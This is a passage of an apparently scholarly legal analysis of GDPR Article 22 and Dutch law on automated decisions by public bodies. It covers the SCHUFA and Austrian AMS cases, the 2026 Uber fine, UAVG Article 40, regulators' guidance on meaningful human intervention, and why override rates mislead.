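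It is also debatable whether the judgment applies within a single organisation. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved, and that one held the information while another issued the refusal. A municipality that runs its own model does both, so Jansen would at least know whom to ask. But the Court's broad definition of a decision does not depend on the number of parties, and a score from another department in the same organisation can determine the outcome just as much. Dutch lawyers also disagree about whether the judgment extends to risk selection, where the score leads to a check rather than a refusal.

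### The Austrian jobseekers

An Austrian case soon raised the question within a single organisation. The public employment service, the AMS, had developed a system to estimate each jobseeker's chance of finding work from data such as age, sex, education and previous employment. The system divided jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low chances. The AMS wanted to concentrate its more expensive support, such as training courses, on the middle group. Advisers would see the proposed group and could change it.

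The Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, before the AMS could introduce it nationwide. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the prohibition that December, partly because the adviser would have the last word. On 21 December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, the Supreme Administrative Court (*Verwaltungsgerichtshof*) set that judgment aside. It held that the calculation could itself be an automated decision, even if the adviser had the last word, if it largely determined the group in which the adviser placed someone. The lower court had to establish whether it would.

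This case is closer to Smit's work than the German SCHUFA case is, because the same public body calculated the score and acted on it. The Supreme Administrative Court did not disregard SCHUFA because of that difference. It sent the case back because the lower court had not examined the effect of the calculation closely enough. It did not find the system unlawful, though people sometimes think it did.

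When a system is not yet in regular use, nobody can count how often advisers follow it, so a court has to predict their behaviour from how their work is organised. If advisers have ten minutes for each jobseeker and must write a justification only when they depart from the group the system proposes, most will probably accept the proposal. Instructions that describe the output as a second opinion would do little to change this.

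### The 2026 fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions that nobody signed, the largest penalty so far under Article 22. The AP reached its decision on a Monday and confirmed it publicly that Friday, 21 August, according to CTV News' *Netherlands fines Uber 825m euros for suspending driver accounts*.

The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. The AP handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The EDPB's official summary from October 2026, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, dates the incidents to between 2018 and 2022, while some news reports gave 2020 to 2022.

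Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and the ratings that customers gave them. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the software temporarily deactivated accounts on suspicion of fraud, and deactivated accounts with low ratings temporarily or permanently. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The AP found that these were solely automated decisions with significant effects, which Article 22 prohibited. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions, in breach of the GDPR's information duties.

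The AP's finding on temporary blocks differs from the Amsterdam District Court's 2021 finding. The court thought such a block was too short to matter much, while the AP looked at the loss of income. The AP seems right on this point, since a driver who lives from week to week may be unable to pay the rent after a short suspension. The same reasoning would apply to a freeze on Jansen's benefit payments.

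Organisations can learn much less from the fine about weak review. The CNIL explains the finding by "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process", and neither its summary nor the EDPB's mentions a reviewer who did too little. The decisions the CNIL lists do not include permanent deactivation for fraud, which Uber had assigned to its risk team and which the court of appeal examined in 2023. The published findings therefore give no standard for judging a hurried or badly informed official. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human being should have looked at the decisions first. That comment does not set a standard either. The 2018 guidelines require more than looking, but a press statement about a company with no reviewers at all is a poor basis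 for concluding that the AP has lowered its standard.

The fine is large even for a company of Uber's size. Fines for this kind of infringement can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Rijo puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the fine is about 1.85% of turnover, a little under half the maximum. Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine, for transferring data to the United States.

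Uber has stopped the violations, according to the EDPB, but has appealed against the fine, and there is no final judgment. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* that the company called the fine disproportionate and said that its current policies include human review and that it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. That last assurance does not cover temporary blocks. If anyone challenges the new arrangements, Uber will have to show what its reviewers do, which it failed to do in 2023.

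### What a reworded Article 22 would change

Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would instead permit organisations to take such decisions, but only in those three situations.

The proposed wording allows automated decisions in only three situations, so it still forbids them in all others. The municipality still could not leave Jansen's application to software unless a law authorised it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026) also criticised the shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. These critics have a point about the symbolism, and perhaps about later interpretation, since courts tend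 to read exceptions to a right narrowly.

The more important change concerns contracts. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation does not count as "necessary" for the contract exception if the organisation could use an effective and less intrusive method. A bank with enough staff to assess loan applications could therefore find it difficult to rely on this exception. Both the Commission's text and the member states' draft of May 2026 would remove that obstacle. The bank would still have to let a rejected applicant ask for human intervention, but it would no longer need to justify making the initial decision without human involvement.

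The dispute narrowed to this contract exception as the member states' drafts moved back towards the present structure. Talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position. It had none when *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported the member states' agreement of 21 October, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. A joint draft report by two parliamentary committees, summarised in June in MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier committee draft.

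In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament's position in February 2027. The package would then miss the target government leaders set in March, which was agreement on all such simplification packages before the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

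The Commission's proposal also keeps the phrase "based solely on automated processing". It does not define human involvement or specify how strongly an official may rely on a score. If it became law, a court would still have to decide whether Smit had judged Jansen's application or only signed the letter.

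## When does Dutch law let a public body decide without a person?

Article 40 of the UAVG, the Dutch implementing act, lets a public body take a high-impact decision without a person if the decision does not rest on profiling and other legislation protects the people it affects. The legislature was thinking of routine decisions, such as awarding child benefit, fining a speeding driver or adjusting a student's grant after a parent's income changes. The government argued that the law leaves so little to judge in these cases that a person adds nothing. According to Verboeket and Van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, the bodies that decide without a person are mainly those that make very many decisions, such as the tax authority and the student finance agency, and they use fixed rules.

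To find out whether a particular system qualifies, a public body has to work through five questions:

1. Does the system take a "decision" in the GDPR's sense?
2. Does that decision have a legal or similarly significant effect?
3. Does it rest on profiling?
4. Does Article 40, or a more specific law, permit it?
5. Does legislation provide suitable safeguards?

The fullest official answer is *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*, which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) sent to the Ministry of Finance on 10 October 2024. The ministry wanted to know whether it needed new legislation for the way the tax authority handles returns. The AP did not investigate the tax authority's systems, so its advice explains the law but does not certify that any of those systems complies.

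### The flag and the letter

The Dutch General Administrative Law Act (Awb) defines a "decision" (*besluit*) as a written decision by an administrative authority that contains a legal act under public law. A letter refusing Ms Jansen social assistance meets this definition, but her flag does not because it doesn't change her rights.

The GDPR's term "decision" is much wider. The AP interprets it as every choice a system makes that has consequences for an individual, and thinks "act" or "choice" would be clearer to Dutch lawyers. In that sense, the model makes a decision when it flags Jansen and another when it does not flag the next applicant.

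The difference affects where people can complain. Jansen can challenge the refusal before an administrative court. Verboeket and Van den Brink explain that someone who objects to the municipality's use of the model in general must go to a civil court, because choosing to use an algorithm is not a decision under the Awb.

### What counts as a serious effect

Almost any automated choice is a decision under the GDPR, so whether Article 22 applies usually depends on the effect. Legal effects are easy to recognise, and tax assessments, fines and permits all have them. For other effects, the AP offers guidance but no definition. Having to supply more information or undergo a foreseeable routine check takes time, but does not normally affect someone significantly. An unannounced home visit that follows from automated selection alone is more drastic. A risk label can also have a significant effect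 if it counts against someone for years or leads to repeated intrusive investigations.

The AP considers how a type of decision could affect people, regardless of its effect in a particular case. It relies on the Amsterdam appeal judgment about Ola, in which the company's fraud score mattered even for drivers the software had marked as not suspicious. A municipality therefore can't exempt its model from Article 22 by pointing to applicants who were paid sooner.

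The AP says that a greater chance of having one's mistakes discovered is not significant in itself, but that a greater chance of serious consequences can be. This distinction is hard to apply because the AP does not say how serious the consequences must be. Suppose two people each forget to report a similar savings account and the software selects only one of them. She has to repay money she was never legally entitled to, and the AP sees no significant effect in a correct application of the law. But if the software selects people from one neighbourhood every year, they will face more corrections and investigations than equally careless people elsewhere, and the AP would call that significant if it were serious enough.

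### When a rule becomes a profile

Whether a rule involves profiling depends on its purpose as well as its content. The AP gives the example of software that picks out amounts above a certain figure. If a different statutory rate applies above that figure, the software is only applying the law to an established fact. If the tax authority chose the figure because people who claim that much tend to make mistakes, the software is profiling them. It also profiles the people it does not select, because marking 1% of applications as risky gives the other 99% a low-risk profile.

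A few months earlier, Pels Rijcken, the law firm that serves as the government's standing lawyer (State Advocate), had applied the definition to ten of the tax authority's selection criteria. In its *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024), the firm classed eight of them as profiling. One selects people who deduct mortgage interest for the first time, because beginners often make mistakes. Another is based on earlier corrections, payment behaviour, fines, post office box addresses and addresses where many people are registered. Of the two criteria that don't count as profiling, one compares a deduction with the statutory maximum for the taxpayer's age, and the other compares a claimed disability tax credit with the benefits agency's records. The firm added that ten profiling criteria among a thousand would be enough to make the use of the whole system profiling.

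It can be hard to tell profiling from applying a legal rule. The benefits office sets aside daycare claims for children who have turned five. In January 2024 Pels Rijcken called this profiling, because it thought the office was relying on experience with parents who claim too much. The ministry then pointed out that children of that age have to go to school, and in March the firm concluded that the software merely applied a legal rule. That conclusion seems generous, because the office sends these claims to an official on the basis that the parents very probably have no right to the money, though some do, which sounds a lot like a prediction.

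### Article 40 and its missing safeguards

Article 40(1) lifts the ban for automated decisions "other than on the basis of profiling" if they are necessary to meet a legal obligation or carry out a task in the public interest. The legislature left profiling out because an official body might hold a group's bad characteristics against someone who does not share them. Only a sector-specific law can authorise decisions based on profiling. The municipality therefore cannot use Article 40 to let its model refuse Jansen, but it could consider the article for software that refuses everyone whose savings exceed the legal limit.

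A fully automated decision would still need safeguards. Article 40(2) tells each public body to take suitable measures, which the AP considers contrary to EU law. Article 22 requires a law that binds the public body, and a law that lets the body design its own safeguards does little to bind it. In the AP's view, nobody may rely on Article 40(2) when judging whether the law protects people sufficiently. The exception in Article 40(1) then works only where other legislation provides the protection.

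The Awb often does. Under that act a public body must have the authority to decide, collect the relevant facts, weigh the interests involved, give a statement of reasons and allow the affected person to object. These duties apply to software as much as to officials, but the AP attaches some consequences to automation:

- If the Awb gives someone the right to be heard before an adverse decision, software cannot take that decision alone, because it cannot know what the person will say.
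- The Awb waives this hearing for most financial claims and debts, but only if a later objection can completely undo the damage. The software must therefore pick out surprising or relatively large demands that could force someone into an irreversible step, and pass them to an official.
- If the public body may hold relevant information that the software cannot process, an official has to look at the case.
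- The software should also look for mistakes that citizens make to their own disadvantage, since the government may not automate only its own protection.

By the same reasoning, an automatic refusal of social assistance looks doubtful even when it follows from a simple savings limit. Jansen may win her objection and receive the arrears, but she will not get back a home she lost while waiting. For vulnerable groups, the AP suggests extra measures, such as a chance to speak to a case handler before the decision. The public body has to work all this out beforehand in its DPIA.

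The cabinet drew a milder conclusion about Article 40. In its response of 3 December 2024, in the Tweede Kamer (Dutch House of Representatives) paper *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2024), it accepted that the safeguards must come from legislation such as the Awb but maintained that the article can remain in force. It promised to look at the article again.

### Where the official stands

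The AP places the human in the loop between the computer's decision and its consequences. People usually imagine this step earlier, with an official studying the application before the municipality decides. But if a person had already taken a meaningful part before the computer's decision, that decision would not be solely automated.

In Jansen's case, the flag is a complete automated decision, but nothing happens to her because of it without Mr Smit's involvement. The flag is still automated, however carefully he works. It is lawful because it does not significantly affect her on its own.

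A work instruction that has Smit review every flag is therefore not enough. The municipality also has to know whether the flag affected Jansen before Smit reviewed it, for example through a frozen payment, a home visit scheduled by the software, or an entry in a fraud file that other departments can read. Smit must also be able to judge whether the model was right to select Jansen, and the AP requires him to know how the model works so that he can do this.

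### Five conditions for risk selection

On this basis the AP concluded that public bodies may use risk selection without a specific law, provided that they meet five conditions:

- The body has investigated the risk of discrimination and dealt with it.
- It periodically checks whether discrimination occurs all the same.
- Being selected has consequences for someone only after meaningful human intervention.
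- The selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
- The affected person can learn of the selection, at the latest when the final decision arrives.

The AP says that the conditions on discrimination prevent a public body from using a selection rule whose criteria nobody can properly test, and gives the weights in a neural network as an example. Someone selected by such a rule could not show a court that it discriminates. If the municipality's model consists of hundreds of weights that nobody can interpret, these conditions could rule it out even if Smit reviews every file perfectly.

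The fourth condition concerns other uses of the score. If a computer stores an unreviewed risk outcome for such uses, or passes it to other organisations, the outcome can easily have significant effects before anyone has reviewed it. The AP considers this unlawful without a specific law that contains the necessary safeguards. A municipality that automatically sent Jansen's score of 82 to the tax authority could break the rule even if Smit granted her benefit the next morning.

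The District Court of The Hague had already taken a similar view in 2020, when it ruled on SyRI, a government system that combined data to detect fraud. According to Pels Rijcken, the court found that a risk report significantly affected someone's private life even if no investigation followed. The government could store a report for two years and tell the police and prosecutors about it if they asked.

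### Two tax returns

The tax authority's software compares every income tax return with a set of selection rules. If no rule applies, it issues the assessment automatically. If one does, it sets the return aside, and an official may check it by hand.

In a hypothetical case, Mr Visser has deducted his mortgage interest for years, and the software does not select his tax return. It does select Ms Bakker's, under the rule about first-time deductions, because she bought her first house last spring.

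The AP sees two separate decisions in Visser's case. The decision not to select him rests on profiling, because the rules placed him among the low-risk taxpayers, but its only result is that the tax authority accepts what he filled in. The assessment is a solely automated decision, since it obliges him to pay and nobody has looked at it. It doesn't involve profiling, because it rests on figures from Visser, his employer and his bank, and the profile hasn't changed any of them. Article 40 permits such a decision, and the AP considers the Awb a sufficient safeguard here. The tax authority must still tell Visser in the assessment that it used risk selection.

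Bakker's selection rests on profiling too. An official then examines her return and at least checks whether the rule's assumption that she made a beginner's mistake is true. With that check, her assessment is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not apply to it. The official may also correct an unrelated error, because that correction is based on the facts and not on her profile. The AP makes an exception if the official does not know how the selection rule works. The intervention is then not meaningful, and because Article 40 does not allow solely automated decisions based on profiling, the tax authority would need a specific law.

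The check may also burden Bakker in ways other than the amount she has to pay. The AP does not regard extra questions, a late assessment or even a full audit of a self-employed person's books as significant, separately or together. It would regard the effect as significant if selection in one year became a reason to select her again in the next, with a full check each time. The tax authority would then have to change or drop the rule. If it needed such an effect, for instance to keep profiles for combating fraud, it would have to ask the legislature for a law.

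The reasoning about Visser is the less convincing half. Suppose he forgot a deduction that an official would have noticed, but the software accepts his return as it stands. He then pays €400 too much because the profile kept his return from an official, even though the profile changed none of the figures. Software that looks for such mistakes, as the AP recommends, would reduce the problem, but it would not show that keeping his return from an official had no effect.

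### The State Advocate's warning

Pels Rijcken had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in March 2024. It treated the selection as a decision made entirely by software, and considered the eventual consequences that the whole selection system could have. A selected taxpayer is legally required to answer questions, may wait longer for an assessment, faces a greater risk that the official will find something else, and may be checked again in later years. The firm thought it very likely that such a decision significantly affects people. Because the selection is based on profiling, Article 40 does not cover it.

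Pels Rijcken considered two arguments against this view. The first is that a manual check does not change what the taxpayer legally owes. The firm thought this technically correct, but replied that officials find more irregularities when they check by hand, so the check can affect the result in practice. The second is that the tax authority may check anybody, with or without software. The firm answered that using this power selectively can itself be a significant effect. It also stressed that no court had decided the question.

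The AP and Pels Rijcken agree on much, including the wide meaning of "decision" and "profiling". But Pels Rijcken sees being checked as already a consequence, while the AP sees it as only the point at which a person decides whether there will be any. For an ordinary query about a deduction, the AP's view seems better. Article 22 exists partly to get a person to look at the case, so it would be odd to require a special law before software could refer a case to a person. Pels Rijcken has the stronger case on a full audit of a small business, which could take up much of the owner's time. The AP barely explains why such an audit isn't significant.

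Çapkurt (2025) points out in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* that the State Advocate's view implied that all risk profiling by Dutch public bodies was unlawful, because no sector had a specific law on it. The ministry asked the AP for a further opinion, and in December 2024 the cabinet adopted the AP's conclusion for the whole government.

### Çapkurt's objections and the government's replies

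Fatma Çapkurt, who teaches constitutional and administrative law at Leiden University, has two objections to the AP's advice. The first is that the five conditions do not fit Article 22. Preventing discrimination and telling people about the selection are duties under the GDPR, but they don't determine whether a decision is solely automated. The second is that the AP asks what the official knows about the algorithm, although Article 22 does not mention knowledge. Çapkurt thinks that, since the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, whether a decision is solely automated depends entirely on how the score affects the behaviour of the official who receives it.

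She is right that knowledge is not enough, because Smit could understand the model perfectly and still follow it every time. The opposite case, in which Smit knows nothing about the model but investigates Jansen's application from scratch, is more awkward for the AP. The score has then hardly determined the outcome, yet on the AP's reading there has been no meaningful intervention. The AP's best defence is probably the practical one that an official who does not know why the software selected a file cannot easily tell whether the reason is good.

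Çapkurt also doubts that a greater chance of discovering errors is harmless. She accepts that anyone who asks the government for money must expect some checking, but she thinks that if a profile alone determines who gets checked, the choice to investigate is probably a decision under Article 22. Her view on this point is close to the State Advocate's.

Her other objection is based on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights rather than Article 22. Profiling interferes with private life, so Article 8 requires a legal basis, which must be more precise the more serious the interference is. In 2017 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that tax inspectors lacked a sufficiently precise basis for using a year of police number-plate photographs to choose which drivers' mileage records to examine. A public body can therefore meet the AP's conditions and still lack the legislation it needs.

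Some systems may still be lawful. Çapkurt discusses the Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam tried out on social assistance applications in 2023. She thinks Article 22 probably did not apply, because staff worked through a checklist before they sent a flagged application for further investigation. The highest court for social security cases has also accepted the general power of investigation in the social assistance act as a basis for risk profiling. Çapkurt could not establish whether Amsterdam told flagged applicants why the model had picked them.

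In a letter of March 2025, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025), the State Secretary for Justice and Security had already defended the AP against the charge of being too lenient. The State Secretary argued that the AP had applied SCHUFA to Dutch practice without weakening it, since both require the human to do more than be present.

After Çapkurt's article appeared, an opposition MP put ten questions about it to the government. In their answers, published in Van Nispen, Van Marum and Struycken's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (2025), the state secretaries conceded part of Çapkurt's first objection. They found it understandable that the conditions do not fully match Article 22, because the AP wrote them for situations outside the ban. That reasoning holds for the conditions on discrimination and openness, but not for the condition on human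 intervention, which is supposed to determine whether a situation is outside the ban.

They wrote that there was no conflict with SCHUFA, partly because the Court had not ruled on national laws that make exceptions. That argument goes too far, because the AP's advice relies on the passages in which the Court lists the safeguards such laws must contain. They agreed with Çapkurt that an interference with private life needs a clear and foreseeable law, and said that the law setting out a public body's task also provides the basis for processing the data. But the tax inspectors who used the number-plate photographs also had a statutory task, and the Supreme Court still required a more precise legal basis.

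After the State Advocate's advice, the House of Representatives asked for a list of algorithms that might be illegal. The cabinet declined to compile one, because the AP reads the ban as not covering selection tools and because the work would go to the people who already register algorithms and assess their risks. Çapkurt called this very strange, since nobody can know whether a tool falls outside the ban without finding out how officials use its scores. In July 2025 the state secretaries agreed that this is practically impossible to establish without documentation, but again refused to make the list. They pointed instead to the public Algorithm Register and to a study of selected cases by a network of public service providers.

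### Legislation up to December 2026

Since 2024, the cabinet has held that risk selection with meaningful human intervention needs no additional legislation. Dutch law has no general legal basis for the use of algorithms by public bodies, as Verboeket and Van den Brink write in their 2026 overview. It has rules for particular sectors, some of which the legislature passed only after the systems they cover were in use. For example, the act on data processing by partnerships provides a legal basis and safeguards for processing that public bodies and their partners were already doing.

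Parliament amended the UAVG with the *Verzamelwet gegevensbescherming* (2026), an act of 10 June 2026 that streamlines and updates data protection law. The AP had advised on a draft in 2020, before the dispute began. During the House debate, *Motie van het lid El Abassi* (2025) cited the AP's view that Article 40(2) falls short of what the GDPR requires. But the government told the Senate that the changes to the UAVG were mostly technical or of limited substance. It left more far-reaching proposals from the Rathenau Institute, which studies technology and society, out of the bill because they needed a fuller debate. On that description, the act was not meant to supply the specific authorisation for profiling that the State Advocate had found missing.

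Changes to the Awb may eventually alter the safeguards. The government held a public consultation on algorithmic decisions and the Awb in 2024. Privacy-Web's *Wetsvoorstel versterking waarborgfunctie Awb* welcomed a separate bill to strengthen the Awb's protection as a valuable step for people who face such decisions. The underlying European rule may also change. In May 2026, a report to the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal, 2026) recorded experts' opinion that the Digital Omnibus changes the safeguards for automated decisions by more than the technical adjustments such packages are meant to make.

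## What makes human intervention meaningful in practice?

Human intervention is meaningful in practice if the reviewing official can find out what the algorithm missed, has the time and freedom to act on it, and does so when the case warrants it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) applied roughly this standard in August 2025, when it asked the tax authority to examine its selection tools. The annex to that request, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), repeats the 2018 guidelines' requirement that the official be competent and have all the relevant data, including anything the affected person can add. The AP also expected the official to go against the algorithm when necessary.

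The annex refers to guidance that the AP published two weeks earlier, on 23 July. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the consultation draft of that guidance, appeared in March with explanations, examples and questions for the people who design a review and the officials who carry it out. Both versions have four parts: the human, technology and design, process, and governance.

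### The legal force of the guidance

The guidance is not law, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens presented the final version as practical help. In the draft, the regulator had warned that it was not a checklist, because not every question suits every process. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) overstates the guidance's force by describing it as mandating clear interfaces. A municipality can organise its review differently without breaking any rule, as long as the review is real.

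But the AP also enforces the GDPR, so its opinion matters. In the annex, the AP cited the guidance when it warned that time pressure or an unclear system can hinder an official so much that a decision still counts as solely automated. The tax authority had reported human intervention for more than three quarters of its 100-odd selection tools. The AP replied that it must now assess whether that intervention was meaningful. The government told the Senate in September 2025 that the AP was concerned that meaningful intervention was sometimes missing, or that the tax authority could not yet demonstrate it.

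The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, published a comparable document in May 2026. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* builds on a longer EDPS paper from September 2025, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. EU institutions can use the checklist to assess themselves, but the EDPS did not design it as a formal test of compliance, and it does not bind Dutch municipalities. It is still useful to them because the EDPS often describes a concrete arrangement where the AP asks an open question.

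### Facts the algorithm does not have

The part on the human starts with what a person can add. If Mr Smit sees only the data the model has already processed and cannot obtain anything else, he can do little more than repeat its calculation. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warned in the draft that such a decision might still be solely automated. In its examples, an algorithm may mistake an unusually high amount for fraud when someone has misplaced a comma, or draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person has a protected address. An official who can phone the person can clear up either mistake in minutes.

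Smit should therefore be able to correct the data and ask Ms Jansen why she moved. But the GDPR limits organisations to the data they need, and the AP points out that a request for information can itself be a burden. Demanding two years of bank statements, for example, would burden Ms Jansen more than asking about her three house moves.

Extra facts don't help an official much if they can't defend a conclusion based on them. In one of the AP's examples, an interviewer thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the applicant a 9 based on the cover letter. The interviewer begins to doubt because a number is easier to justify than an impression. An employer's instructions can also take away an official's discretion. The AP describes a firm that handles insurance claims and tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Those reviewers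 may have no real choice, even if they read every page of a file.

The AP also asks whether officials could make the decision without the algorithm. Someone who joined the benefits department after it began using the model may never have assessed an application without it. If one person cannot master both the subject and the model, the AP suggests a team of specialists, though this helps Jansen only if the specialists discuss her case with each other.

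### The red label

The part on technology and design covers what the official sees and in what order. A red risk score suggests that someone has committed fraud, even if it means only that the file resembles earlier ones. People also tend to hold on to the first information they get, which psychologists call anchoring. If Smit first reads "potential fraudster", he may think Jansen moved three times to hide something. If he first reads her letter, he may see a tenant who could only get temporary contracts.

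A number shown in a neutral colour can still be uninformative. The AP gives the example of a risk score of 0.5, which means little to someone who doesn't know which data produced it or how other people score. One alternative is to describe the risk in words. Jansen's screen could show "three addresses in two years, irregular income", which Smit can check. The AP adds that a different presentation may change decisions, so a municipality that varies its screens must make sure it still treats applicants equally.

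Software can also limit the official's options. If Smit's screen offers only "grant" and "refuse", he cannot ask for one more document, although he could before the municipality bought the system.

The EDPS recommends showing a confidence score with every output. This may backfire, since Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in a fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. If the screen shows "96% certain", Smit may stop reading just when the model is confident but wrong. It seems safer to show him the score after he has recorded a first opinion.

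The AP also warns against the opposite mistake, algorithmic aversion, in which people distrust an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate than they are. An official who rejects flags on principle reviews them no better than one who accepts them all.

### Twelve minutes per file

The AP doesn't prescribe a minimum time per file, since the right amount depends on the decision. It asks how many files officials assess each day and whether they have to reach a minimum number, which encourages them to hurry. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift, with no other tasks during the review. A maximum gives officials time to think. In an eight-hour day without breaks, Smit has 12 minutes per flag if he gets forty flags and 48 minutes if he gets ten. In 12 minutes he can read a short file, but he can't also phone Jansen, wait for her rental contracts and study them.

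Targets can make human review ineffective, even when the procedure seems adequate. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that recovered supposed overpayments of welfare between 2016 and 2019, employees were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices. The EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices issued.

The timing of the intervention also matters. If an algorithm delivers a complete outcome, such as labelling a pupil a "slacker", the official can only approve or reject it. The AP thinks a thorough analysis at this stage can still be meaningful. However, an official has more influence if the algorithm supplies information on one aspect and leaves the conclusion to a person.

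People with formal authority to overrule an algorithm may also fail to use that authority because they don't know how or are afraid to. In another of the AP's examples, a manager sees immediately that a monitoring system has linked an alert to the wrong employee, but nobody has explained how to change this. Polish employment officials, whose handbook warned that the system recorded every change, rarely departed from its results.

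The AP concludes that an organisation should not punish officials for mistakes they make when overriding the algorithm, but adds that wrong decisions may still have consequences. These statements are compatible if managers treat mistakes the same way whether the official followed the algorithm or overrode it. If Smit has to explain himself only when he rejects a flag, accepting is always safer for him. The EDPS advises organisations to record and analyse every override, which could create the same imbalance unless someone also analyses the flags that officials accepted.

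### What happens to a reviewer's doubts

Governance covers what the organisation is responsible for and cannot leave to the official who signs. At this level, intervention is no longer meaningful when nobody acts on what officials notice. Suppose Smit sees that the model flags almost everyone who has moved twice. He can correct his own files, but his colleagues will keep receiving the same wrong flags until someone changes the model. The AP wants organisations to adjust the algorithm after such feedback, without making officials responsible for supervising the whole process. It also advises organisations to test the system with officials before using it, to find out how long a review takes and which facts the model leaves out, and to add the results to the DPIA.

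The EDPS is more demanding. It says officials who supervise a system should be able to stop it without fear of reprisals if they suspect a general fault. After a failure, the institution should look for causes rather than someone to blame. It should also reconsider the human procedure whenever it updates the model, because officials may have learned to recognise errors that the new version no longer makes.

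For decisions with legal effects, the EDPS wants more than one person to review the case independently. In the invented municipality, every refusal of social assistance would then need two officials. They must work independently because a second official who knows the first one's conclusion may follow it. If both start with the same red score, they will be less independent than they seem, even if they never speak to each other.

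### Objections from the consultation

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) summarised the responses to its draft guidance in *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), without naming the respondents, who included public bodies, companies and academics. Several asked about the document's legal status and wanted clearer definitions of a "decision" and of "significantly affects". The AP left both terms out of the final guidance and announced separate work on them. It did address AI literacy, which several respondents had raised. According to Digital Policy Alert, the AP expects reviewing officials to be AI-literate in the final text.

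The objection about opaque models is probably the most serious. Some respondents argued that meaningful intervention is impossible if nobody can explain the algorithm in terms a person understands, as with some machine learning systems. The AP was more optimistic in its draft, pointing to techniques under development that might give enough insight. The respondents are right that Smit can't evaluate a reason nobody can give him. He could still assess Jansen's application from the beginning, but then he would do all the work himself, and the municipality would gain only a way to choose which files he reads.

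Respondents also feared that organisations would blame individual officials for mistakes caused by wider choices, while using the officials' presence to make the system look legitimate. They used the term "policy washing" for building a political decision into technology so that nobody takes responsibility for it later. For example, if an alderman wants to spend less on social assistance, the municipality could lower the threshold for a flag from 70 to 60. The change would look technical, and Smit would notice only that he had more files. One respondent proposed that larger organisations appoint a senior person to answer for the whole process.

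Some respondents thought an algorithm should never produce a finished decision for an official, which is stricter than the AP's view. Others asked what power an organisation has over the company that develops its software. A municipality that buys a model may be unable to hide the score or correct the data unless it required these options in the contract.

In its own response, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) called for intervention that is "active, informed, empowered, and accountable". Few people would disagree, but a municipality still has to find out whether Smit's reviews fit that description.

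### What the override rate leaves out

The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of outputs that officials reject or change. The AP calls it a starting point for further investigation, and the EDPS includes it among the figures management should receive.

Suppose the municipality's model flags 1,000 applications in a year. In 300 of them, the applicant is entitled to the benefit, so the flag is wrong. Smit and his colleagues overturn 50 flags and grant those applications, and refuse the other 950. Of the 50 overturned flags, 40 were wrong and 10 were right.

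- Override rate: 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%
- Share of wrong flags caught: 40 ÷ 300 ≈ 13%

The municipality has refused 260 people who were entitled to social assistance and paid ten who were not. With the review it made 270 mistakes, compared with the 300 it would have made by refusing everyone the model flagged.

Other departments could report the same override rate with very different results:

| Department | Wrong flags per 1,000 | Wrong flags overturned | Correct flags overturned | Wrong flags caught | Mistakes after review |
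|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smit's department | 300 | 40 | 10 | 13% | 270 |
| Careful officials with an accurate model | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Officials who overturn 50 flags at random | 300 | about 15 | about 35 | 5% | about 320 |

The override rate is 5% in every row, although the officials in the second department are perfect and those in the third do more harm than good. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS concludes only that such a figure raises questions about the officers' independence, and the figure alone doesn't justify a stronger conclusion.

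A higher override rate would not prove much either. If officials overturned 300 flags at random, the override rate would be 30%, the same as the share of flags that are wrong. They would catch about 90 wrong flags, more than twice as many as Smit's department, but they would also overturn about 210 correct ones, leaving 420 mistakes in total. A municipality therefore needs to know both how many wrong flags its officials catch and how many correct flags they overturn. It should not make the override rate a target, because officials could meet a 10% target by rejecting every tenth flag.

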